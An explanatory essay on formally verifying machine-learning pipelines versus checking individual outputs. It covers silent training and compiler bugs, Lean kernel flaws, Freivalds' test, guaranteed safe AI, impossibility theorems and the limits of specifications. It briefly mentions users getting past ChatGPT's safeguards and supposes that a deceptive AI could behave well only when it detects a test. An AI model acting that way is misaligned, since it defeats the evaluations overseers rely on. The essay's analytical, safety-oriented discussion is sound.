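# Formal verification of whole machine-learning pipelines versus checking model outputs: what is feasible, and when

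## What can be verified in a machine-learning system

Formal verification means proving, by machine-checked or exhaustive reasoning, that a system meets a specification in every case the specification covers. A specification states in a formal language what a program, model or output must satisfy, for example that a sorting routine returns its input in ascending order or that a flight controller never divides by zero. The idea goes back to the late 1960s, and parts of the aircraft industry now rely on it. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes an analyzer that checks avionics programs of up to a few million lines for run-time errors. It also describes CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code does.

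Machine learning fits this tradition badly because nobody writes its most important part, the weights, by hand. Engineers write a training program that adjusts these millions or billions of numbers until a network using them does well on examples. Other software then runs the network for users. The machine-learning pipeline consists of the training data, training code, compilers, chips, trained weights and the software that runs them. Some researchers want proofs that cover the whole pipeline. Others focus on output checking, which means testing or proving that a particular answer, program or proof from a model meets a specification, regardless of how it was produced.

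### From data to output

Errors can enter as soon as developers collect, clean and label data. *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines* (Urban, 2024) warns of "insidious silent bugs" in data preparation. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) adds that sensors and human annotators introduce mistakes, and that a model trained on a biased dataset will most likely be biased.

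Training code runs the network on examples, scores the results and adjusts the weights to improve the scores. A mistake can make it score the wrong thing. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) to the reward function, which does the scoring. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the error went unnoticed for a long time and affected three Claude models: Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

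Training code uses a gradient to determine which way to move each weight. The gradient measures how much the score would change if that weight changed slightly. Libraries such as PyTorch derive gradients from the network's code by automatic differentiation, and a bug there can produce a wrong gradient with no error message. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches for silent bugs of this and other kinds, and that found 31 in PyTorch. Of these, 74% had been in the library for more than three years. The usual check, which runs the same operation on two kinds of processor and compares the results, misses 96% of them.

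A compiler translates the network into kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), and it can make mistakes. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li et al., 2026) examined 296 high-priority bug reports about PyTorch. In 57 of them (19%), the compiler produced a model that gave wrong outputs without a crash or a warning. One such bug kept OLMo, a large language model, from converging in training.

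A processor with a hardware fault can also return a wrong result without an error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by Google's Gemini team that such events could affect training every week or two. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions during the training of Meta's Llama 3 model to silent data corruption. That figure can include only the corruptions that somebody noticed.

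Even if every earlier stage worked, the network may have learned a rule that fails on inputs unlike its training examples, or that gives a different answer when someone alters the input slightly. These faults are in the weights that training produces, so nobody can find them by reading the code.

Inference software, which loads the weights and serves answers, can make a good network give bad answers. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes Anthropic's findings. A routing error affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour, a misconfiguration on some servers corrupted outputs, and a latent compiler bug affected another model for almost two weeks.

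Last comes the output itself. It may simply be false, as when a language model invents a citation, with nothing broken anywhere upstream.

### Four claims behind one word

Most of these failures produce wrong numbers without triggering an alarm, so knowing that a system is "verified" would be very useful. But "verified" can mean four different things, each with its own kind of evidence.

Verifying a machine-learning system can mean proving that its code implements the intended algorithm. For example, one might prove that a differentiation routine returns the true derivative of every function it accepts. Such a proof is about the program text, before anyone runs it.

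Verification can mean establishing execution integrity, the property that an operator carried out a particular run as declared. *Sable* (2026) explains why a customer might want evidence of this. Someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model gets text back but cannot tell which model wrote it, or whether the provider rounded the weights more coarsely than advertised or cut the answer short. In verifiable inference, the provider attaches evidence that the output equals F(W, x, r), where F is the declared computation, W the weights to which the provider publicly committed in advance, x the prompt, and r a random seed the provider did not choose.

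Verification can mean proving that a trained network has a stated property on all inputs in a range. Dolcetti and colleagues describe the usual form of such a property, a precondition on the input paired with a postcondition on the output, and cite an airborne collision avoidance network for which researchers proved several. One such property might be that the network does not output "clear of conflict" in any encounter where the other aircraft is within a given distance and approaching.

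Verification can also mean proving that a single output meets its specification. For example, if a model writes a sorting program, someone can prove that the program sorts. The proof does not involve the model, its training or the servers it runs on.

None of the four implies another. Correct training code will still produce a biased network if its data is biased, and a faulty chip can corrupt a run of code that has been proved correct. Evidence of execution integrity shows only that the declared computation took place, even if the code was buggy. A theorem about the collision-avoidance network holds however its weights were produced, so it is not evidence that the training code was correct, and it gives a pilot little assurance if the device on board has different weights. A broken pipeline will often produce a correct answer, so checking one answer doesn't show that the next will be correct.

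The closest thing to an exception is the inference from a network to its output. If a network provably has some property on every input in a range, then its output for a particular input in that range has the property too, provided the software ran exactly those weights in exactly the arithmetic the proof assumed. The inference therefore depends on execution integrity and correct arithmetic code as well as the theorem. Urban and Miné note a similar requirement in the avionics software standard, under which verification of source code does not count for the compiled program unless the developers also certify the compilation.

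### Proof, testing and the trusted base

Testing runs a system on chosen inputs and checks the results. It is good at finding faults but can rarely rule them out. A grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, tiny by modern standards, can take about 10^1888 different values. No test campaign can cover a noticeable fraction of these, but a proof can cover them all.

Urban's lectures give a small example with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. One neuron computes a + b + 4, which is between 4 and 6. A second computes a/2 + b/2 + 3, which is between 3 and 4. A later neuron subtracts the second value from the first. An analyzer that keeps only the end points of each range calculates that the result is at least 4 − 4 = 0 and at most 6 − 3 = 3. This single step proves that the result never exceeds 3 for any of the infinitely many possible inputs.

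The analysis is also too conservative. The two neurons share their inputs, so the difference is a/2 + b/2 + 1, which lies between 1 and 2. If the specification had required a result of at most 2.5, the network would have met it, but the analyzer would have raised a false alarm. The analyzer is sound, meaning that it never accepts something that violates the specification, but it is not complete, because it cannot confirm everything that meets the specification. Rice's theorem implies that no tool can decide correctness for every program, so, according to Urban and Miné, a tool must give up full automation, generality or completeness.

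The best-known automatic solvers are SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers such as Z3, which check a neural network by searching for a counterexample. As Dolcetti and colleagues describe, an engineer encodes the network as a set of constraints and adds the negation of the specification, and the solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. If it finds some, they give an input on which the network violates the specification. If it shows that none exist, the specification holds. If it runs out of time, the result is inconclusive. Solvers have a good record on conventional software. In one avionics programme that Urban and Miné review, a solver proved 95% of the proof obligations unaided, and people helped with the rest.

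Proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), are less automated than other verification tools but can prove a wider range of properties. People or AI systems write the proofs, and a small core program called the kernel checks each step. A sound kernel rejects invalid proofs, even if the author was careless or was a language model guessing.

That condition concerns the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a verification result to be reliable, such as the proof checker, the hardware and the stated assumptions. Several incidents in 2026 revealed flaws in Lean's trusted base. On July 28, its developers released a fix for a bug in the kernel. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), a malicious program could cause the kernel to accept a proof of False, from which every other statement follows. The kernel had skipped a check on certain unused parameters. Lean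 users can run a second, independently written checker called nanoda, which did not have this bug. However, the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that the original offending proof, in a repository on the Collatz conjecture, also passed a week-old version of nanoda because of a second, unrelated bug.

Faults outside the kernel can also mislead. In September, the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean to display check marks beside a nonsensical few-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the fault to a low-level routine for cutting up strings. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a compression program with Lean proofs for its core functions. The program still had a memory error, inherited from the Lean runtime, and its archive reader, which had no proofs, used a size field from the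 input file without checking it.

Proofs are still useful despite this. The kernel bug was an implementation error, not a flaw in the underlying logic, and a user could reach it only by bypassing Lean's normal front end. An honest author was unlikely to trigger it by accident, but the risk is greater where the producer of a proof could gain from fooling the checker. The same essay on the compression program cites a 2011 study that tested CompCert with random programs and found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimization passes. Proof therefore seems to work where people apply it, and the practical task is to keep the unproved parts small and well examined. Slides from Lean (2026) describe one way to do that, in which several teams write kernels independently and any disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug.

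### Why checking can cost less than producing

Checking one output can be far easier than verifying the person, program or network that produced it, because verifying the producer means understanding everything it might do. The classic demonstration is a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

Freivalds' test checks a claim that a matrix C is the product of two n-by-n matrices A and B without recomputing AB, which takes about 2n³ additions and multiplications by the schoolbook method. The test compares A(Br) with Cr, where r is a random vector whose entries are each 0 or 1 with equal chance. This takes three matrix-vector products (Br, A(Br) and Cr), at about 2n² operations each. If C is correct, the two sides always agree.

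A wrong C passes one round of the test with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a nonzero entry D_jk. The test passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. Entry j of Dr is D_jk·r_k plus a sum that does not involve r_k. With the other entries of r fixed, switching r_k from 0 to 1 changes entry j by D_jk, which is not zero, so at most one of the two values of r_k can make entry j zero.

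A two-by-two case reaches that bound. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the true product has rows (2, 1) and (4, 3). Suppose the supplier returns a matrix C with rows (2, 1) and (4, 5). With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr both equal (2, 4), so the check misses the error. It also misses the error with r = (0, 0). With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (1, 3) but Cr is (1, 5), and with r = (1, 1), A(Br) is (3, 7) but Cr is (3, 9). Two of the four possible vectors therefore expose the error.

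The error probabilities of independent rounds multiply, so after 20 rounds a wrong product survives with probability at most 1/2^20, about one in a million. For n = 10,000, the 20 rounds take about 1.2×10^10 operations, less than a hundredth of the 2×10^12 needed for the schoolbook product. The result is probabilistic, so it isn't a proof, but it is much stronger than an ordinary test because the bound holds for every wrong C, including one that an adversary designed. The checker doesn't need to know where C came from. In a worked example in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a language model supplies it.

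The guarantee has three conditions. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that the bound applies to a fixed incorrect product, so the supplier must commit to C before learning r; a supplier who knew r could tailor an error to it. The auditor also needs access to the matrices, which a company with secret weights may not grant. Finally, the test assumes exact arithmetic. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds at each step, so the two sides can differ slightly even when the supplier is honest.

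The saving also does not carry over to every computation. Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying a matrix by a single vector. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) observes that a direct Freivalds check then takes as much computation as the multiplication itself, and reduces the work of checking by preparing an encoded copy of each matrix in advance. The larger limitation is that few of the things people ask a language model for have a specification as short and complete as C = AB.

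### The disagreement

Dolcetti and colleagues say that few verification methods address the entire pipeline, and argue that a system is safe only if all its components and their interactions are safe. Researchers who share this view want to formally verify the training code, the network, the inference software and the hardware, since a fault at any stage can invalidate a proof about the rest. Other researchers think such extensive proofs are not yet feasible. They would check each output against a specification and have the model try again when a check fails, which they expect to deliver much of the benefit sooner.

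Both sides can cite published research. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 that applied formal methods to machine-learning systems. It concludes that testing is insufficient for such systems, but lists scaling formal methods to large models and integrating them with training among the remaining problems. Part of the dispute is about how much labour a proof of each stage takes and how quickly that labour is getting cheaper. The rest is about how much of what people want from an AI system can be written as a condition on a single output, and how much harm a system could cause even if every output passed its check.

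## The argument for proving the whole system safe

Tegmark and Omohundro make the most ambitious case for proof in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They want powerful computers to run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification. George Necula proposed the idea in a 1998 thesis, for modest guarantees about how a program handles its data. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, chips would check the proof before running a program, and similar checks would control whether laboratories, drones and other dangerous equipment could operate. In one of their scenarios, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. With the checks in place, the design software would not produce the virus, and the DNA synthesizer and drones would not operate.

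Tegmark and Omohundro think language models are too messy inside to verify easily, so most of this code would not be a neural network. Networks would still do the learning. AI tools would then extract the algorithms the networks had found and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. People would stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI, and no AI would write the proof checker.

A year later, 17 researchers including Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a broader family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). They call these approaches guaranteed safe AI, and each has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the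 world model predicts.

### What a guarantee looks like

Suppose an AI system controls a pump that gives a patient one dose of a drug every hour. According to the world model, between 50% and 80% of the drug in the blood remains after an hour, and a dose of d units raises the concentration by d. The safety specification is that the concentration never exceeds 10.

If the concentration is at most 10 now and the next dose is at most 2, then the concentration after that dose is at most 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10. The same reasoning applies every hour after that. So a pump that never gives more than 2 units at a time meets the specification forever if the patient starts at or below 10.

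This is the strongest kind of guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues describe, a proof that covers all inputs relative to the world model. They also accept a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. For example, if the chance that the patient retains more than 80% of the drug in any hour is at most one in a million, the chance of exceeding the limit in a day is at most 24 in a million. Where nobody can find a proof or define the harm formally, they would accept an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier gets more computing time.

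None of this requires a theorem about the network's weights. The pump's proof depends only on the size of each dose, so a few lines of code that compare each proposed dose with 2 are enough, whichever network proposed it. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the guarantee to the AI agent together with the hardware and software around it, so a verifier may check the plans or programs the agent proposes. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise suggest requiring a safety proof for each action an inscrutable system recommends. Guaranteed safe AI therefore includes a demanding form of output checking, in which the specification covers an output's effects on the world.

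### Five premises and their objections

Neither paper presents its case as a list, but the argument comes to this:

1. Tests cannot cover every case.
2. A capable adversary will find the cases that they miss.
3. Only a proof covers all of them.
4. Engineers can design useful systems for which safety proofs exist.
5. AI will make those proofs cheap.

Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the limits of testing with ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before release and whose safeguards users got around within a day. They note that incomplete testing can still support some guarantees. If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without needing a test driver to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This evidence is weak, because a vehicle that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. Reaching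 95% confidence takes about three million miles without an intervention, and even then the result applies only to conditions like those of the test. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous vehicles, and a deceptive AI system could behave well only when it detects a test.

Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges. About 25% of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for combining theory with testing but weaker evidence for formal verification, because engineers made most of that progress with calculations and safety margins, not machine-checked proofs.

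Whether an untested case leads to an attack depends on how hard it is to find. Tegmark and Omohundro reason that if a flaw exists, a sufficiently powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI) may well find it, and a malicious one will exploit it. But a flaw can be harmless if no attacker has the resources to find it. For example, every encrypted file has a key that opens it, but a random guess at a 128-bit key has one chance in about 3.4 × 10^38 of being right. Defenders can therefore try to make attacks impractical instead of impossible. Attacks become easier as attackers improve, however, so untested cases are most worrying in systems that must withstand AI much more capable than today's.

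A proof covers every case within its world model, but an adversary can look for attacks outside it. A patient with failing kidneys might retain 90% of the drug, so the concentration could reach 0.9 × 10 + 2 = 11 even though the theorem about the pump would still be true. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack on a chip in which a rare instruction charges a hidden capacitor that eventually opens a back door. A proof about the chip's ones and zeros would not cover the capacitor. They list hardware models with proven error bounds as an unsolved problem, and models of biology or society will be harder to bound than models of chips.

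The premise about design depends on how much of the system needs a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that the advantage of neural networks lies in learning, so verified code could replace a trained network without losing performance. They were encouraged by progress in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. But in 2023 nobody had converted a large language model into readable code, and Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that an AI system might need to be an AGI before it could turn all its knowledge into code. Some researchers think that would be too late. A gate such as the pump's dose limit avoids the conversion, but it guarantees only what its designers can state as a condition on each action.

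The hope that proofs will take little effort rests on the difference between finding a proof and checking it. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, that takes only 300 lines of Python. Finding a proof is harder because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but the search is smaller if the proof can be split in half. In their simplified arithmetic, a direct search covers 2^(2n) candidates, while searching for the two halves separately covers 2^n + 2^n. For n = 20, splitting the proof reduces the search from about a trillion candidates to about two million. The calculation leaves out the work of finding the intermediate statement that joins the halves, and making proofs easier to find does not make the specification easier to write.

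### Does every safe system have a proof?

To support their case, Tegmark and Omohundro argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. If they are right, the lack of a proof is a sign of danger.

Gödel's completeness theorem concerns first-order logic, the standard language of formal mathematics. Here, a model of a set of axioms is any structure in which all the axioms hold, and is unrelated to AI models. Gödel showed that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A statement that can't be proved from them therefore fails in at least one model, but not necessarily in the one that matches the actual system.

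In the pump example, suppose the engineers know only that patients retain between 50% and 90% of the drug each hour, and they take this as an axiom. They cannot prove that doses of 2 units are safe, because the axiom allows for a patient who retains 90%. But if their actual patient retains 70% and starts at or below 10, no dose will take the concentration above 0.7 × 10 + 2 = 9. This patient is therefore safe, but the engineers cannot prove it until they measure the patient's retention and add the result as an axiom.

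Measurement does not always help. Peano arithmetic, the usual first-order axioms for the whole numbers, has models with extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and causes harm only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program will run harmlessly forever, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem nobody can prove this from the axioms. The completeness theorem then implies that in some model the program does cause harm, at a time step labelled with one of the extra numbers, which no real clock will ever reach. Stronger axioms let us prove this program harmless, but some other harmless program will then lack a proof.

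Tegmark and Omohundro try to avoid such cases by noting that real computers have finitely many states. This works for a closed machine. If the axioms list every state and transition and exclude all others, only one machine satisfies them. If that machine is safe, a list of every state it can reach proves it. But the list may be impossibly long, since one gigabyte of memory has 2^(8.6 billion) possible states, a number with about 2.6 billion digits. A shorter proof needs some regularity, like the pump's dose limit, and a trained network may not have any. The finite-state argument also covers only the computer, while the harms that Tegmark and Omohundro fear happen outside it.

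The completeness theorem implies that if no proof of safety exists from the engineers' axioms about a system, those axioms are compatible with a violation. Any confidence in the system's safety must then come from something other than those axioms.

### Rice's theorem and design for verification

Even where proofs exist, no general procedure can sort safe programs from unsafe ones. Rice's theorem rules out such a procedure for safety, as it does for correctness, because the theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

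Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates the difficulty using a program that solves a puzzle and then opens a safe. If the puzzle is to run some other program to its end, the safe opens exactly when that other program halts. Anyone who could always predict whether the safe will open could therefore predict whether any program halts, which Alan Turing showed is impossible. Another of Pérez-Acle's programs searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. To prove that this program never opens the safe, a verifier would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture.

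Engineers can get around Rice's theorem because they choose which programs to run. No algorithm can decide, for every possible dosing program, whether it will ever request more than 2 units. But an engineer can put any such program behind a wrapper that cuts larger requests to 2 units and gives no dose if no request arrives in time. The combination provably meets the specification, whatever the program inside does. In this approach, called design for verification, engineers structure a system so that the proof is short, and they reject designs they cannot prove safe.

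Sound rules will also reject some safe designs. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound rulebook of n bits leaves out some compliant program of about n bits. A time limit makes every rule checkable, but in the worst case the check takes nearly as long as the limit. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. The pump's wrapper prevents an overdose but does not ensure that the patient gets enough of the drug, which would need its own specification and proof.

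### What the recent impossibility results rule out

Several authors have used these classical theorems to argue that certain guarantees about advanced AI are impossible. Their results depend heavily on how they define their terms.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. An accurate system never gives a false answer, though it may answer "don't know". A system is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

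The simplest version of Panigrahy and Sharan's proof builds a program G around an AI system A that always gives an answer. G runs A on G's own code to find out whether G halts. If A answers that G halts, G loops forever; otherwise, G halts at once. An accurate A cannot answer that G halts, because G would then loop forever. So G halts, and anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove it, but A cannot give the correct answer. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other properties, including whether a program ever enters a state on a list of harmful ones.

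This rules out a verifier that people can rely on completely and that also settles every question a human can settle. It does not prevent anyone from proving a particular system safe. A verifier that answers "don't know" about G has made no mistake, and a developer who wants a proof has no reason to build G. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case. Some of the potential confusion comes from the first version of their paper, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which used "safe" for a system that never makes a false claim. Most people mean something else by safe AI.

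Gumbau Mezquita (2026) reaches a broader conclusion in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper defines a safety property as a set of functions that a program may compute, and an AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and modify itself without restriction. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can certify every such system. Limiting the hardware to finite machines does not help, because by Trakhtenbrot's theorem no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite configurations. But Gumbau Mezquita grants that an algorithm can decide whether one fixed finite configuration is safe, so an engineer could in principle certify a particular machine, although the computation required may be enormous.

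Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether self-modification will preserve safety. The theorem assumes a modification procedure that turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. Developers can design a procedure that does not fit this assumption by having it install a new version only if that version comes with a valid safety proof, and otherwise keep the old one. This system would not count as an AGI under Gumbau Mezquita's definition, because its self-modification is restricted, but it might still become much more capable.

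Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems is that a verifier that observes only finitely many outputs can always miss a violation elsewhere. This is a sound objection to testing, but Gumbau Mezquita applies it too broadly, to every verifier that finishes in finite time. A verifier can also reason about code. For instance, the range calculation on Urban's two-input network covers infinitely many inputs in a single step.

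The result with the most official backing is the one whose proof least supports its headline claim. NIST, the US standards institute, announced on June 9, 2026 that its scientist Apostol Vassilev had proved that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which contains the proof, Vassilev defines a system as secure if attackers cannot force it to depart from a policy that marks some prompts as unacceptable. He then adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of the incompleteness theorem to show that some truths about unacceptable prompts have no proof that a given checker will accept.

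The unprovable truth has the form "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n", where x is an unacceptable prompt. If the checker could confirm such a statement for a large n, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one and then output x, which would make the statement false. But the statement is about how far the text of x can be compressed, not whether x is harmful. Suppose a policy bans exactly the prompts that contain the word "bomb". Chaitin's argument applies to this infinite set, yet a simple text search enforces the policy perfectly. The theorem therefore does not show that every set of guardrails has a hole.

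Guardrails do fail in practice, and Vassilev also gives a better explanation for this: human language is ambiguous, so attackers can hide a harmful request in innocent-looking text. No text search captures what people mean by "harmful". The record of successful attacks is reason enough to follow NIST's advice to search constantly for new attacks, update regularly and prepare to recover quickly, with the aim of making new exploits cost more than attackers can afford.

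### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put guaranteed safe AI into practice through a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA published the programme's first thesis in early 2024, and work began in the middle of that year. In the second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains how the plan had changed by May 2026. Ammann directs the programme and co-wrote the 2024 paper with 16 others.

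ARIA originally wanted to show that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verifiable "gatekeepers". Its programme had three technical areas: scaffolding (later renamed tooling), machine learning and applications.

ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning area and moved the £18 million it had set aside for fine-tuning models into tooling. Ammann explains that frontier AI advanced faster than expected. ARIA probably concluded that general-purpose models were becoming good enough at formal work that it no longer needed to train its own. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, and its applications can include purely digital systems.

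The pivot is evidence about timing and politics, and nothing in Ammann's account suggests that the mathematics failed. Faster AI progress makes large-scale proof more plausible but leaves less time to persuade governments to require it. The new plan emphasizes the correctness of what AI systems produce, such as code, chip designs and scientific models, more than guarantees about the AI systems themselves.

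The second thesis funds four kinds of tooling. Theorists are looking for a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. Infrastructure teams are designing databases that let many AI agents work on proofs in parallel and can require a valid proof before storing a change. A third group is working on how people can steer and review this work. Ammann expects the trusted base to shrink towards specifications and their surrounding assumptions as proof search scales up, so this group's tools should expose edge cases and hidden assumptions. The last strand covers questions such as who decides what level of risk is acceptable and how a regulator can tell that a proof refers to the system in question.

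For systems with neural controllers, the tooling is meant to support certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of a system a number that falls as the system runs, showing that the system will settle down. A neural network can learn a candidate function, and a small trusted checker can then confirm that it works. Ammann also describes designs that combine a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller, and certify how the three behave together.

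Applications start with cybersecurity. Ammann cites the precedent of HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, and Ammann is betting that AI will change that. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tooling but still had some left for applications. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann lists as open questions whether to hold another call for applications before then and whether it is safe to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

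## Specification: what the theorem would have to say

A proof shows only that a system meets its specification, so someone first has to write a specification worth meeting. The October 2025 essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* distinguishes two ways a system can still go wrong. The program may not do what the specification requires (the spec-implementation gap), or the specification may not match what people need to be true in the world (the world-spec gap).

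The drug pump from the previous section could have either gap. Suppose its specification limits each dose to 2 units. A programmer adds a feature that doubles the next dose after a missed one, but puts the doubling after the dose limit check, so the pump sometimes gives 4 units. This is a spec-implementation gap, and an attempt to prove the program correct would expose it. Now suppose the program is correct but a nurse fills the pump with a double-strength solution. Every dose meets the specification but contains twice as much of the drug as the doctor intended, which is a world-spec gap that no proof about the program can reveal.

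In a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used Python testing library Hypothesis, divides the problem more finely, into four levels: properties (things that should always or never be true), the specification, the implementation and reality. There is a substantial gap between each level and the next. Hypothesis skips the specification and uses randomized inputs to test directly whether the program satisfies the properties.

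### From derivatives to harm

The easiest theorem to state about a machine-learning pipeline is that the gradient code computes the true derivative. For every program f that the library accepts, and every input x at which f has a derivative, the code should return f′(x). The derivative has had a precise definition since the nineteenth century, but the theorem also needs a formal account of which function each program computes. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, note that verification tools need accurate specifications of both the programming language and the desired behaviour.

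Even this theorem is easy to get wrong. Many networks use the function ReLU(x), which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. ReLU has a kink at 0 and therefore no derivative there, so libraries usually return 0 by convention. The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, however, the library returns 0, because it uses 0 as the derivative of both ReLU terms. The theorem is therefore false for gradient code that works as its developers intended. A correct version would exclude inputs at which any intermediate step has a kink and state how much rounding error to allow.

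The optimizer is the part of the training code that uses gradients to change the weights. A theorem that it follows a published update rule can be stated using only arithmetic. The simplest rule multiplies each gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. The only difficulty is choosing which published rule to use.

For example, a popular refinement called momentum keeps a running total of past gradients, and it has two versions. The first multiplies the old total by 0.9, adds the new gradient, and then multiplies the new total by the learning rate. The second also multiplies the old total by 0.9, but it multiplies each gradient by the learning rate before adding it. The versions agree while the learning rate stays constant. But suppose the gradient is 1 at each of the first two steps, and an engineer cuts the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 between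 them. At the second step, the first version moves the weight by 0.01 × 1.9 = 0.019, and the second moves it by 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1. A proof that code implements one version does not cover the other, and neither proof shows that the trained network will perform well.

A bound on the model's error on new data depends on something outside the pipeline, the probability distribution D from which new examples come. If a test set contains n independent examples from D, and nobody used them to build the model, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2nε²). With 10,000 examples and an ε of 1.52 percentage points, that probability is about 1%. So if a classifier gets 3% of the test examples wrong, its developers can be 99% confident that its true error rate is at most about 4.5%.

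"Error", "independent" and "probability" all have formal definitions. The distribution D can be defined mathematically too, but nobody can write down the actual distribution of next year's patients or prompts. If a hospital buys a new scanner, its images may no longer come from D, in which case the theorem no longer applies. Goldhaber and Omohundro propose a library that would formally specify all the popular machine-learning methods, with provable bounds on their behaviour. Such a library could be used to state and prove this kind of theorem, but its users would still have to judge whether D matches their situation.

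The hardest theorem to state is the one people most want, that the model never helps cause serious harm. "Never" is easy to formalize as a claim about all inputs, and an output is just a string of symbols, but "help", "cause" and "serious harm" are hard to formalize. Computer scientists have formal definitions of causation, but these depend on a causal model, and nobody has one that includes everyone who might read a chatbot's answer. Harm also depends on context. For example, a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone posts it with the wrong caption.

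A developer could replace harm with something easier to define, but *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* warns that specifications of human values would be exploitable. A system that optimizes hard enough will find outputs that satisfy the specification but defeat its purpose.

### Expensive specifications and missing ones

Mike Dodds, of the formal-methods company Galois, argues that most software is closer to the hard end of this range than people assume. The company's *Specifications Don't Exist* separates tasks that are difficult from tasks that are merely expensive. Verifying GCC, a widely used compiler, would be expensive. Researchers have already built a verified compiler, and Dodds bets that a crash programme could do the same for GCC for less than about $2.2 billion. Verifying a web browser would be difficult, because nobody can say formally what a web browser is.

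According to Dodds, the most useful specifications tend to be mathematically clean and easy to reason about. They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings. Designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (minimal operating-system cores) have specifications like this, and they are also where formal verification has succeeded. A gradient routine can be specified this way too, but "serious harm" has no clear boundary, and people disagree about what it includes.

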